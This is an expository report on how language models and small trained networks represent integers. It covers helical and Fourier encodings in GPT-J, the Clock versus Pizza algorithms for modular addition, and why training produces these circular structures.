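Days and months return to where they started, but the integers never do. Language models nevertheless place integers on circles, several at once, and combine these with a line along which the position grows with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the activation at the token for a number a as

h_a = C B(a), with B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)).

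B(a), read as a column, is a list of coordinates that depend only on the number a. The matrix C has one column per coordinate and maps B(a) into activation space. The points lie on an ordinary helix when there is a single period, but when there are several, the circles share one axis and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix. They use the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so B(a) has nine entries.

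### The number 17

The linear coordinate of 17 is 17. On a circle of period T, its angle is 360° × 17/T. Whole turns return to the same point, so its position on the circle depends only on the remainder when 17 is divided by T.

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle | (cos, sin) | Turn when 1 is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.809, 0.588) | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.309, −0.951) | 36° |
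| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | (0.482, 0.876) | 3.6° |

Large periods give a rough idea of the number, and small periods narrow it down. Suppose noise shifts each angle by up to 15°. On the circle of period 100, this is about four numbers, so 17 could be anything from 13 to 21. On the circle of period 10, the same error is less than half a step, so the last digit is still clearly 7. The last digit alone would leave ten candidates (7, 17, 27 and so on up to 97), but only one of them lies between 13 and 21. The circles of periods 2 and 5 add no new information in principle, because an odd number that is 2 more than a multiple of 5 must end in 7. But their steps are larger, so they tolerate more noise.

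A line also makes neighbouring numbers hard to tell apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to the activations of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for the numbers 0 to 99. The fit was excellent (R² = 0.997), but over this range that still means a typical error of about 1.6. In a test they call preliminary, adding numbers by adding their positions on the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. The line has other uses, however. Subhash Kantamneni notes in a blog post on the paper that it isn't clear how a model could decide which of two numbers is greater from Fourier features alone.

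For period 2, the circle reduces to two points on a line. For a whole number a, sin(πa) is always zero, and cos(πa) is 1 if a is even and −1 if a is odd, so adding one flips the sign of the cosine. In GPT-J's fit, the column of C for sin(πa) has negligible length, so the nine-entry helix has only eight usable coordinates.

### Digits and waves

Kantamneni and Tegmark built on two earlier findings. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260 and decomposed its scores for the possible answers into waves. For 15 + 93, the wave of period 520 is high around 108 without peaking exactly there, while the wave of period 2 is high at every even number. The sum of the five strongest waves peaks at 108. Zhou, Fu and colleagues also found periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings (the vectors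 that number tokens have before the first layer) of many pretrained models. When they trained a model of the same design on addition from scratch, it used only long periods and was less accurate, but starting it with pretrained embeddings fixed this.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fitted a separate circular probe for each digit. On numbers left out of the fit, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases did so less than 20% of the time. Reversing the signs of both coordinates on a digit's circle should add five to that digit modulo 10, so changing the middle digit of 375 should give 325. In Llama 3 8B, this produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, against 0.1% for a random replacement, and about half the results were close.

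The circle for the units digit is the Fourier plane of period 10. The circle for the tens digit differs from the plane of period 100, because its angle stays constant from 10 to 19 and jumps by 36° at 20, while the angle in the period-100 plane changes by 3.6° at every step. In a least-squares fit over 0 to 99, the period-100 circle accounts for 97% of the variation in the tens-digit circle, so a probe for either will largely fit the other. The difference is important for a description by a generator, because adding one on the tens-digit circle turns 19 by 36° but leaves 18 in place, and no fixed rotation does both.

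### Fitting the helix and intervening on it

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods by running GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360, each of which is a single token, and taking a Fourier transform of the activations after the first layer. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. The researchers were more cautious about long periods, and chose 100 partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The spectrum is sensitive to the range. With 361 numbers instead of 360, the peak at period 2 disappeared, although later interventions confirmed that this period matters.

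The leading principal component of the activations jumps sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J encodes three-digit numbers differently. The component is close to a straight line between 0 and 99, so the helix was fitted only to that range.

The fit uses prompts of the form "a + b =". At each layer, it first reduces the activations at the token for a to 100 principal components. This loses nothing, because the token comes before b and so has only 100 different activations. The fit then uses least squares to find the matrix that best turns B(a) into the reduced activation, and maps the result back to the full space. In each direction, nine coefficients must fit 100 values, so a helix can fail to fit, unlike the cycling maps discussed earlier, which fit any set of independent vectors exactly.

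For the intervention, they took a prompt such as 20 + 31 and replaced the activation at the first number with the fitted activation for another number, say 17. They measured how much this raised the logit of the new answer, 48, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. They compared the helix with circles alone, the first nine principal components, and a degree-nine polynomial in *a*. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J.

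| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

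For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the whole activation, and the circles alone recover 82%. The principal components, a strong baseline, recover 74%. The components do better than the helix on rounded division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J's activations contain information about numbers that the helix misses.

The circles alone do nearly as well as the helix, so the linear coordinate seems to add little, but this comparison does not cleanly test whether GPT-J uses a line. The circle of period 100 never repeats between 0 and 99, and its two coordinates can reproduce about 61% of the variation of a straight line. The fit also has trouble separating the line from this circle. The columns of C are nearly perpendicular, except that the column for the line overlaps with the column for the sine of period 100.

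Several controls support the fit. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, it still outperformed the principal components. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix's directions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. They also fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, …, 93 onto it. Each landed roughly in the right place (93, for instance, fell between 89 and 95). However, all these tests interpolate within the fitted range rather than predict numbers beyond it.

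The helix and the circles also fit better than the alternatives in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B for most numbers of coordinates. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the result to numbers in ordinary sentences. In six models from three families, probes based on sines and cosines could decode numbers they had not been fitted on. The importance of Fourier features varies between models. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues recovered only 23% of the causal effect from Fourier-aligned directions in Google's Gemma4-12B-it, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark also claim that the models add numbers by adding angles, a method called the Clock algorithm, but a good fit for the inputs does not establish this.

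### Peaks without readable remainders

A peak in a Fourier spectrum is weaker evidence for a usable circle than it looks. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models such as Mamba, and static word vectors. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

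They compare these peaks with a stricter property: whether a linear classifier can read the remainder of n after division by T from the embedding of n. If the numbers from 0 to N − 1 are sorted into T groups by remainder, the Fourier power at period T and its harmonics equals N times the variance of the group averages. When this power is zero, the averages coincide, and a logistic regression cannot do better than guessing. A large power shows only that the averages differ. The members of each group may still be scattered so widely that the groups overlap, so a peak does not guarantee that the classifier can read the remainder.

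Fu and colleagues prove this with embeddings that consist of a single number,

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. Take T = 10 and the numbers from 0 to 999. If B is tiny, the points form ten tight clusters on the line, one for each last digit. If B is greater than 9A, they lie in ordinary numerical order, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 over and over again. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut the line into at most ten intervals, so it gets at most 10.9% of the numbers right. Yet the power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because B moves all ten group averages by the same amount.

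This happens in trained networks too. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. They scored the classifier with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. For the remainder after division by 10, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It did no better than chance on those of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10. The LSTM's embeddings vary most in the directions that would have to encode the last digit.

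The peaks remained after every change to the training text and every limit on how much of it the transformer could use at once, but the last digit did not always stay readable.

| Training of the transformer | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
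| Each number redrawn at random, with frequencies preserved | chance |

Frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, while readable remainders depend on which words and other numbers occur near a number. The architecture also matters. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored 78 and 77. Using fewer layers didn't improve the LSTM's score, but Fu and colleagues did improve it by adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream. The effect of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, depends on the architecture. Changing from AdamW to Muon raised the transformer's score from 72 to 85 but lowered Mamba-2's from 80 to 77.

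Readable remainders also seem to help a model learn addition. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these transformers on addition, the one pretrained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one pretrained on random numbers.

In the larger pretrained models tested, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, κ is at least 98 for division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, κ is near chance in most of these models but reaches 84 in DeepSeek-V3. For division by 3, it is 99.8 in Llama 3 8B. The list of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 is therefore incomplete for some models.

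Arithmetic alone can produce the same structure if numbers span several tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each output token is the sum of two input tokens and a carry, modulo 1000. Both optimizers led to sharp peaks and almost perfectly readable remainders. When each number and sum fitted into one token, no sum had to wrap around, and the embeddings varied with the optimizer and the random seed.

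In base 15, the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 were readable, but in base 16 none were. Fu and colleagues attribute this pattern to 10 and 15 being products of two different primes, which lets addition modulo 10, for example, split into independent problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, while 16 = 2⁴ does not split this way. The explanation is plausible, but three bases are too few to confirm it, and even in base 16, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether the inputs are.

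Tests for a group action should examine individual numbers as well as averages. The average embeddings for the ten last digits can form an orderly circle even if a 36° rotation does not move the embedding of 17 close to that of 18.

### What "plus one" does to a helix

If numbers do lie on a helix, the effect of adding one follows from the formula for B(a). In each Fourier plane, the point (cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)) turns by 360°/T, just as the months turn by 30°. The linear coordinate increases by 1. Together,

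B(a + 1) = D B(a) + e₁,

where D leaves the linear coordinate alone and applies the rotation R(2π/T) in each plane, and e₁ has a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere. From 17 to 18, the planes of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 turn by 180°, 72°, 36° and 3.6°, while the point moves one unit along the axis. With a single circle, this is the motion of a screw.

A rotation of the whole nine-dimensional space cannot take B(a) to B(a + 1). Rotations about the origin preserve length, but the squared length of B(a) is a² + 4, which grows from 293 to 328 between 17 and 18. Moving the centre of rotation doesn't help, because repeated rotation keeps a point at a fixed distance from the centre, while the helix extends without limit. No other nine-by-nine matrix works either, because its first row would have to produce a + 1 as a weighted sum of a and the sines and cosines. The constant 1 would then also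 be a weighted sum of those functions, which it is not, even over the range from 0 to 99.

The step becomes a matrix once a constant coordinate is appended that equals 1 for every number:

[[1, 1], [0, 1]] (a, 1)ᵀ = (a + 1, 1)ᵀ.

Let G be the matrix with this block and the rotations R(2π/T₁), …, R(2π/T_k) along its diagonal. G maps each number's representation to that of the next number. In a network, the constant can come from a bias term or from any direction in which all number activations have the same non-zero value. The circles may also be stretched into ellipses in activation space, and then G acts on them as a rotation only in the coordinates of B(a). GPT-J's columns are nearly perpendicular, which limits one source of this distortion, but unequal column lengths can also cause it.

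The n-th power of the new block is [[1, n], [0, 1]], including for negative n, so the map from n to Gⁿ is a representation of the integers under addition. Only the zeroth power of G is the identity, so the group acting on the helix is the infinite group of integers. With the circles alone, the group would be the finite cycle C₁₀₀, because periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all return to the start after 100 steps, which makes 99 + 1 equal to 0. For addition in GPT-J, the interventions distinguish the helix from the circles only by the gap between 7.21 and 6.83, and they use inputs that never go once around the largest circle.

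The block [[1, 1], [0, 1]] also has no counterpart among the actions of cyclic groups described earlier. No change of coordinates makes it orthogonal, because its powers grow without limit. The only line through the origin that it maps to itself is the line of points (x, 0), so it cannot be split into two independent one-dimensional blocks. In a real representation of a finite group, every preserved subspace has a complementary subspace that is also preserved.

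Fractional steps are mathematically defined. With N = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], N² is zero, so the series for exp(tN) stops after two terms and gives [[1, t], [0, 1]]. A half-step moves the point half a unit along the axis and rotates it in each plane by half the angle of a full step. In the plane of period 2, this is a turn of 90°, which takes 17 from (−1, 0) to (0, −1). The new point lies along the sine direction, whose column in C is negligible, so the part of the activation that marks odd and even would vanish.

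Experiments cover only a finite range, and 0 to 99 is not closed under addition. Of the 10,000 pairs of numbers in it, only 5,050 have a sum below 100. Addition is therefore not a group action on that range, because some starting points lead outside it. One can still treat the range as part of the integers and test a step wherever its start and end both lie in the range. GPT-J's jump at 100 suggests that the model itself has a boundary there, and that whatever takes 98 to 99 in its activations doesn't take 99 to 100.

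## How small networks trained on modular addition add angles

Addition modulo a fixed number p has no boundary like the one at 100 in GPT-J, so a network can learn the whole addition table of the cyclic group C_p. Researchers have analysed the individual weights of small networks trained on this task. Many of these networks place numbers on circles and produce the right angle for the sum, but researchers disagree about whether they compute that angle by rotating anything.

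### A transformer trained on addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and it predicts a + b modulo 113 at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

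Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network uses an algorithm that later papers call the Clock. The embedding gives each number a the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is the number of times the circle goes round as a runs through all 113 numbers, so the two coordinates span a Fourier plane of period 113/k. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates of a and b:

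cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For each candidate answer c, the output weights multiply these values by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and add the results, which gives cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all others.

The network does this at five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score nearly as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. Four more networks that differed only in their random seed used three or four frequencies each.

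### Three plus five, modulo seven

For p = 7 and frequency 2, each step of one is a turn of 2 × 360°/7 = 102.9°. The number 3 therefore lies at 308.6°, the point (0.623, −0.782), and 5 lies at 514.3°, which is the same as 154.3°, the point (−0.901, 0.434). The identities give

0.623 × (−0.901) − (−0.782) × 0.434 = −0.223,

(−0.782) × (−0.901) + 0.623 × 0.434 = 0.975.

The point (−0.223, 0.975) lies at 102.9°, the angle for the number 1. This is the correct answer, because 3 + 5 = 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. Adding the angles directly gives 308.6° + 154.3° = 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°.

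The scores show how more frequencies help.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 1.60 with two and 3.50 with three. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer has the same score.

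### A rotation that depends on the input

The two identities are a matrix product in disguise:

[[cos wb, −sin wb], [sin wb, cos wb]] (cos wa, sin wa)ᵀ = (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b))ᵀ.

The matrix is R(wb), the rotation by the angle of b. If b's embedding is (x, y), then R(wb) = xI + yJ = [[x, −y], [y, x]], where J is the quarter turn from the start of this report. For b = 5, the matrix is [[−0.901, −0.434], [0.434, −0.901]].

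The network's weights do not contain this matrix, because a rotation stored in the weights would add the same number to every input. A Clock network needs a fixed rule for multiplying two vectors, the same rule used to multiply complex numbers x + iy. The rotation for "plus one" appears only when 1 is one of the inputs. The two inputs are interchangeable, because applying R(wa) to b's vector gives the same result. In "August plus six", one input is a point and the other a group element, but here both come from the same group, and the algorithm does not treat either one as the point.

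Fixed weights can only add up multiples of the two vectors, so the products have to come from a nonlinear part of the network. Attention is one such part, since it multiplies a vector copied from each token by a weight that also depends on the tokens. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's weight on the first number is close to ½ + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave of a single frequency, and that almost all the remaining weight goes to the second number. If v(a) is the vector that the head copies from a, its output is

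(½ + g(a) − g(b))v(a) + (½ − g(a) + g(b))v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + (g(a) − g(b))(v(a) − v(b)).

Multiplying out the last term gives the mixed products −g(a)v(b) − g(b)v(a). In the simplest case, g(a) = γ cos(wa), with γ constant, and v(a) = (cos(wa), sin(wa)). The second coordinate of the mixed products is then −γ sin(w(a + b)), which is the sine that the Clock requires. The first coordinate is −γ(cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b))), which contains the required cosine plus an unwanted term that depends on a − b.

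Only two of the four heads multiply this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns, so their products largely cancel, and together they just make the embeddings larger. The MLP must therefore do most of the multiplication at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

The evidence for the summed angle is strong, wherever the products come from. The map from the MLP neurons to the logits relies almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) account for 93% to 98% of the variation over all pairs of a and b. Adding one to b therefore turns the point in the plane of frequency 14 by about 44.6°, whatever a is. The weekday and month experiments did not demonstrate this kind of response to a changed input.

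The network also depends on these directions. When Nanda and colleagues removed them from the MLP activations, the loss (the average penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer) rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Keeping only these directions halved the original loss.

### Adding the vectors instead

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to weight all tokens equally, so it could not multiply a and b. These networks still learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but they used an algorithm Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza.

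The Pizza starts from the midpoint of the two embedding vectors, E_a and E_b. The school formulas for adding two cosines or two sines give

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the two angles, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. Adding a full turn to the sum gives the same angle but shifts half the sum by half a turn, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, with some on each side of the centre. The regions closest to each of these lines look like slices of a pizza.

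For 3 + 5 in the example above, the midpoint is (−0.139, −0.174), at 231.4°, which is half of 462.9°. It is 0.22 from the centre, because 3 and 5 are nearly opposite each other on this circle. For the other pairs with sum 1, the midpoint's distance from the centre is 0.62 for 0 and 1, 0.90 for 2 and 6, and 1 for 4 with itself.

The network then has to double the angle. An MLP can do this approximately with absolute values, which it builds from two neurons as |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), this gives

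|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)),

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin(w(a + b)).

For 3 + 5, the left-hand sides are −0.035 and 0.196, which give a point at 100.2°. The correct answer is at 102.9°, and neighboring numbers on the circle are 51.4° apart, so the point is close enough to give the right answer. Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated combinations in their networks.

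The Pizza's score for candidate c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. This factor is zero when the inputs are exactly opposite, so the Pizza fails on those pairs. On an ordinary clock face, for example, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. When p is odd, no two inputs are exactly opposite, but noise can still cause errors on nearly opposite pairs.

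Using several circles helps because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues also found three companion circles with twice the frequency of the main ones. On a companion circle, the midpoint is cos(w(a − b)) · (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))), which already has the full angle. When inputs are opposite on the main circle, they coincide on its companion and the factor cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so output weights with reversed sign give the right answer. However, the companions contribute little to the final predictions.

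### Telling the two apart

Since the Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, a small change to E_a has the same effect as the same change to E_b. In the Clock, the effects generally differ. Zhong and colleagues measured this with gradient symmetricity, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two vectors. Their second measure, distance irrelevance, is the variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its variation among all pairs. It is low if the logit depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the Pizza.

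| Measure | Learned attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 100% | 91.4% |

With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a − b. The other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. For an isolated circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

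A later experiment varied the share of learned attention continuously from none to all. As the share increased, networks with circular embeddings changed from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks may use a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

Circles are less common than these comparisons suggest. By a strict measure of circularity, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest put the numbers on a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left all of the rest for later study.

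### Does the Pizza apply a group element?

Adding E_b shifts every point of the plane by the same amount, and these shifts do not form an action of C_p. The shift for 0 should leave every point where it is, but adding E₀ = (1, 0) moves every point to the right. Two shifts by E₁ should equal one shift by E₂, but 2E₁ is longer than E₂.

After the doubling step, replacing 5 by 6 in the pair (3, 5) correctly turns the direction from 102.9° to 205.7°, the direction of 2, apart from the approximation error. But the length also increases from 0.22 to 0.90, and a rotation cannot change length. No other linear map can serve as "plus one" either. The pairs (3, 5) and (4, 4) both give points at 102.9°, at distances 0.22 and 1 from the centre. Because these points lie in the same direction, a linear map would have to scale both distances by the same factor, but adding one to the second number in each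 pair makes the first distance about four times as large and reduces the second to 0.62.

C_p acts on the directions if we ignore the lengths. With a single circle, the directions are enough to determine the answer, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor doesn't change which candidate scores highest. With several circles, the answer also depends on the lengths, which determine how much each circle counts.

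If both inputs increase by one, the midpoint rotates exactly. The average of any two vectors that rotate together does the same, so this is no evidence that the network has learned to add. The Pizza therefore produces the right angle without applying b's rotation to a's vector. A researcher who looked only at the angle of the output could easily mistake the Pizza for the Clock.

### Is the Clock common?

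Later work suggests that networks with learned attention are closer to the Pizza algorithm than the original comparison implied. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs and transformers of one to four layers with many settings. They describe most first-layer neurons with a model they call the simple neuron. A simple neuron's input to its ReLU is a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency, with no product terms.

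Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, needed products of waves to describe their neurons. The results differ partly because they described the neurons' outputs, and the ReLU creates products from a sum of waves. But if a Clock multiplied in the attention heads, there would also be products in the neurons' inputs. McCracken and colleagues found terms in a + b before the ReLU, but mostly in the later layers of deeper transformers.

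One proposal is that all these networks follow one template, called the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number in that range is in both {3, 10, 17, …} and {10, 23, 36, …}. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to provide such remainders. Instead, each neuron is active for numbers on one arc of its circle, and the right answer is the number that lies on the active arcs at every frequency.

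Adjacent numbers on these circles need not be consecutive. In the plane of frequency 14 modulo 113, adding one rotates a point by 44.6°, but the nearest points to a are a + 8 and a − 8. When the modulus is prime, every non-zero number generates the group, and each frequency puts a different generator next to zero, so adding one has no special role as the basic step.

The template also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues model the score as a sum of m cosines with random frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm as long as

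m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. A single frequency never gives a lead above 0.0016. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and so did the number of frequencies in their trained networks. One-layer MLPs without a learned embedding are an exception because they use all the frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Since the template covers both the Clock and the Pizza, however, its success can't show whether a network rotates anything.

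A follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), addresses that question more directly. It groups the neurons by frequency and studies the shape that each group's inputs form over all pairs (a, b). For simple neurons, this shape depends on each neuron's two phases, the positions where its waves in a and b peak. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the points fill the disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm uses. If the phases are independent, the points lie on a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions, which keeps the two angles separate.

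They examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the frequency group they plotted for each network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and both networks formed the same disc. They also trained 703 networks of each of four types on addition modulo 59 and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. In transformers with fixed and with learned attention, these pairs lay close to the diagonal a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. In an MLP that receives the two vectors side by side instead of added, the pairs spread out, and the shape was a torus. By one measure, the distance between the distributions of these pairs was 0.03 for the two kinds of transformer, but at least 0.17 between either of them and this MLP.

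The shapes in deeper networks were classified by counting their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and encloses a cavity. From the second layer on, the transformers' discs often turned into circles, and the logits formed a ring. All the networks therefore end with roughly the same circle of answers, whether they start from a disc or a torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally. Their theorem alone cannot establish this, because it assumes simple neurons, each a wave in a plus a wave in b, and such a sum can never equal a wave in a + b. The conclusion depends on how well real neurons fit that assumption, and some neurons in the learned-attention networks also contained a term in a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in those networks as a weak source of nonlinearity.

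The two kinds of transformer are not identical either. When a later paper recomputed the measures of Zhong and colleagues, the values for the two kinds overlapped, so neither measure was always enough to determine which kind of attention a network had. But the distributions still differed, and the later paper's own table lists the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong". The safest interpretation is that learned attention adds some multiplication to a computation that otherwise resembles the Pizza. This fits the network of Nanda and colleagues, in which two of the five frequencies had heads that multiply.

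### Why training leads to waves

All of these networks learned their circles and waves during training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a trained network in which each of the 512 neurons responds to a single frequency, and together the neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains such results for networks that have no attention and square the input to each neuron instead of applying a ReLU. At the start of training, every neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Within each neuron, one frequency then grows quickly and suppresses the others, and the starting weights determine which one.

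Training also aligns the phases. If a neuron's input waves have phase φ, the wave in its output weights ends up with phase 2φ. A short calculation shows why this is useful. The neuron computes

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = 2cos²(w(a − b)/2) · (1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)).

Squaring has doubled the angle, and the phase with it. Multiplying by the output weight cos(wc + 2φ) and averaging over neurons with evenly spread phases leaves

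cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Pizza's score with a squared cosine in place of the absolute value, and here the doubling is exact. So the result resembles the Pizza rather than the Clock in the setting where the theory explains training best.

Because of the factor in a − b, the scores summed over all frequencies have two smaller peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the main peak at a + b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer, 1, scores highest, but 6 (from 3 + 3) and 3 (from 5 + 5) score above the remaining numbers.

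He and colleagues describe this as learning the group's irreducible representations, and their proof also covers other finite groups. The network learns a representation only in the sense that each neuron's weights contain the values of one wave, which are entries of the rotation matrices. The network adds these entries and squares the result, but it never has to multiply a matrix by a vector. The theory assumes that training covers the complete addition table, so it doesn't explain how a network learns to answer pairs it hasn't seen.

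In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) study the order in which the circles form in an MLP trained on addition modulo 97. According to their analysis, the output weights form a circle first, then the embeddings do. The training signal that reaches the earlier layers is a weighted sum of output weight vectors. Once those vectors lie in one plane, the signal does too, and weight decay shrinks any component perpendicular to that plane. Within the plane, equally spaced points minimise the loss.

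Instead of arranging its output vectors in a circle, a classifier with 97 possible answers could spread them over 96 dimensions, with the same angle between any two. Tan and colleagues calculate that this lowers the loss by at most a constant, while the extra weight-decay penalty grows in proportion to the number of answers. The circle is therefore the better solution when weight decay is strong enough. However, they assume that the output weights settle in a single plane, whereas the networks studied by Nanda and colleagues used several.

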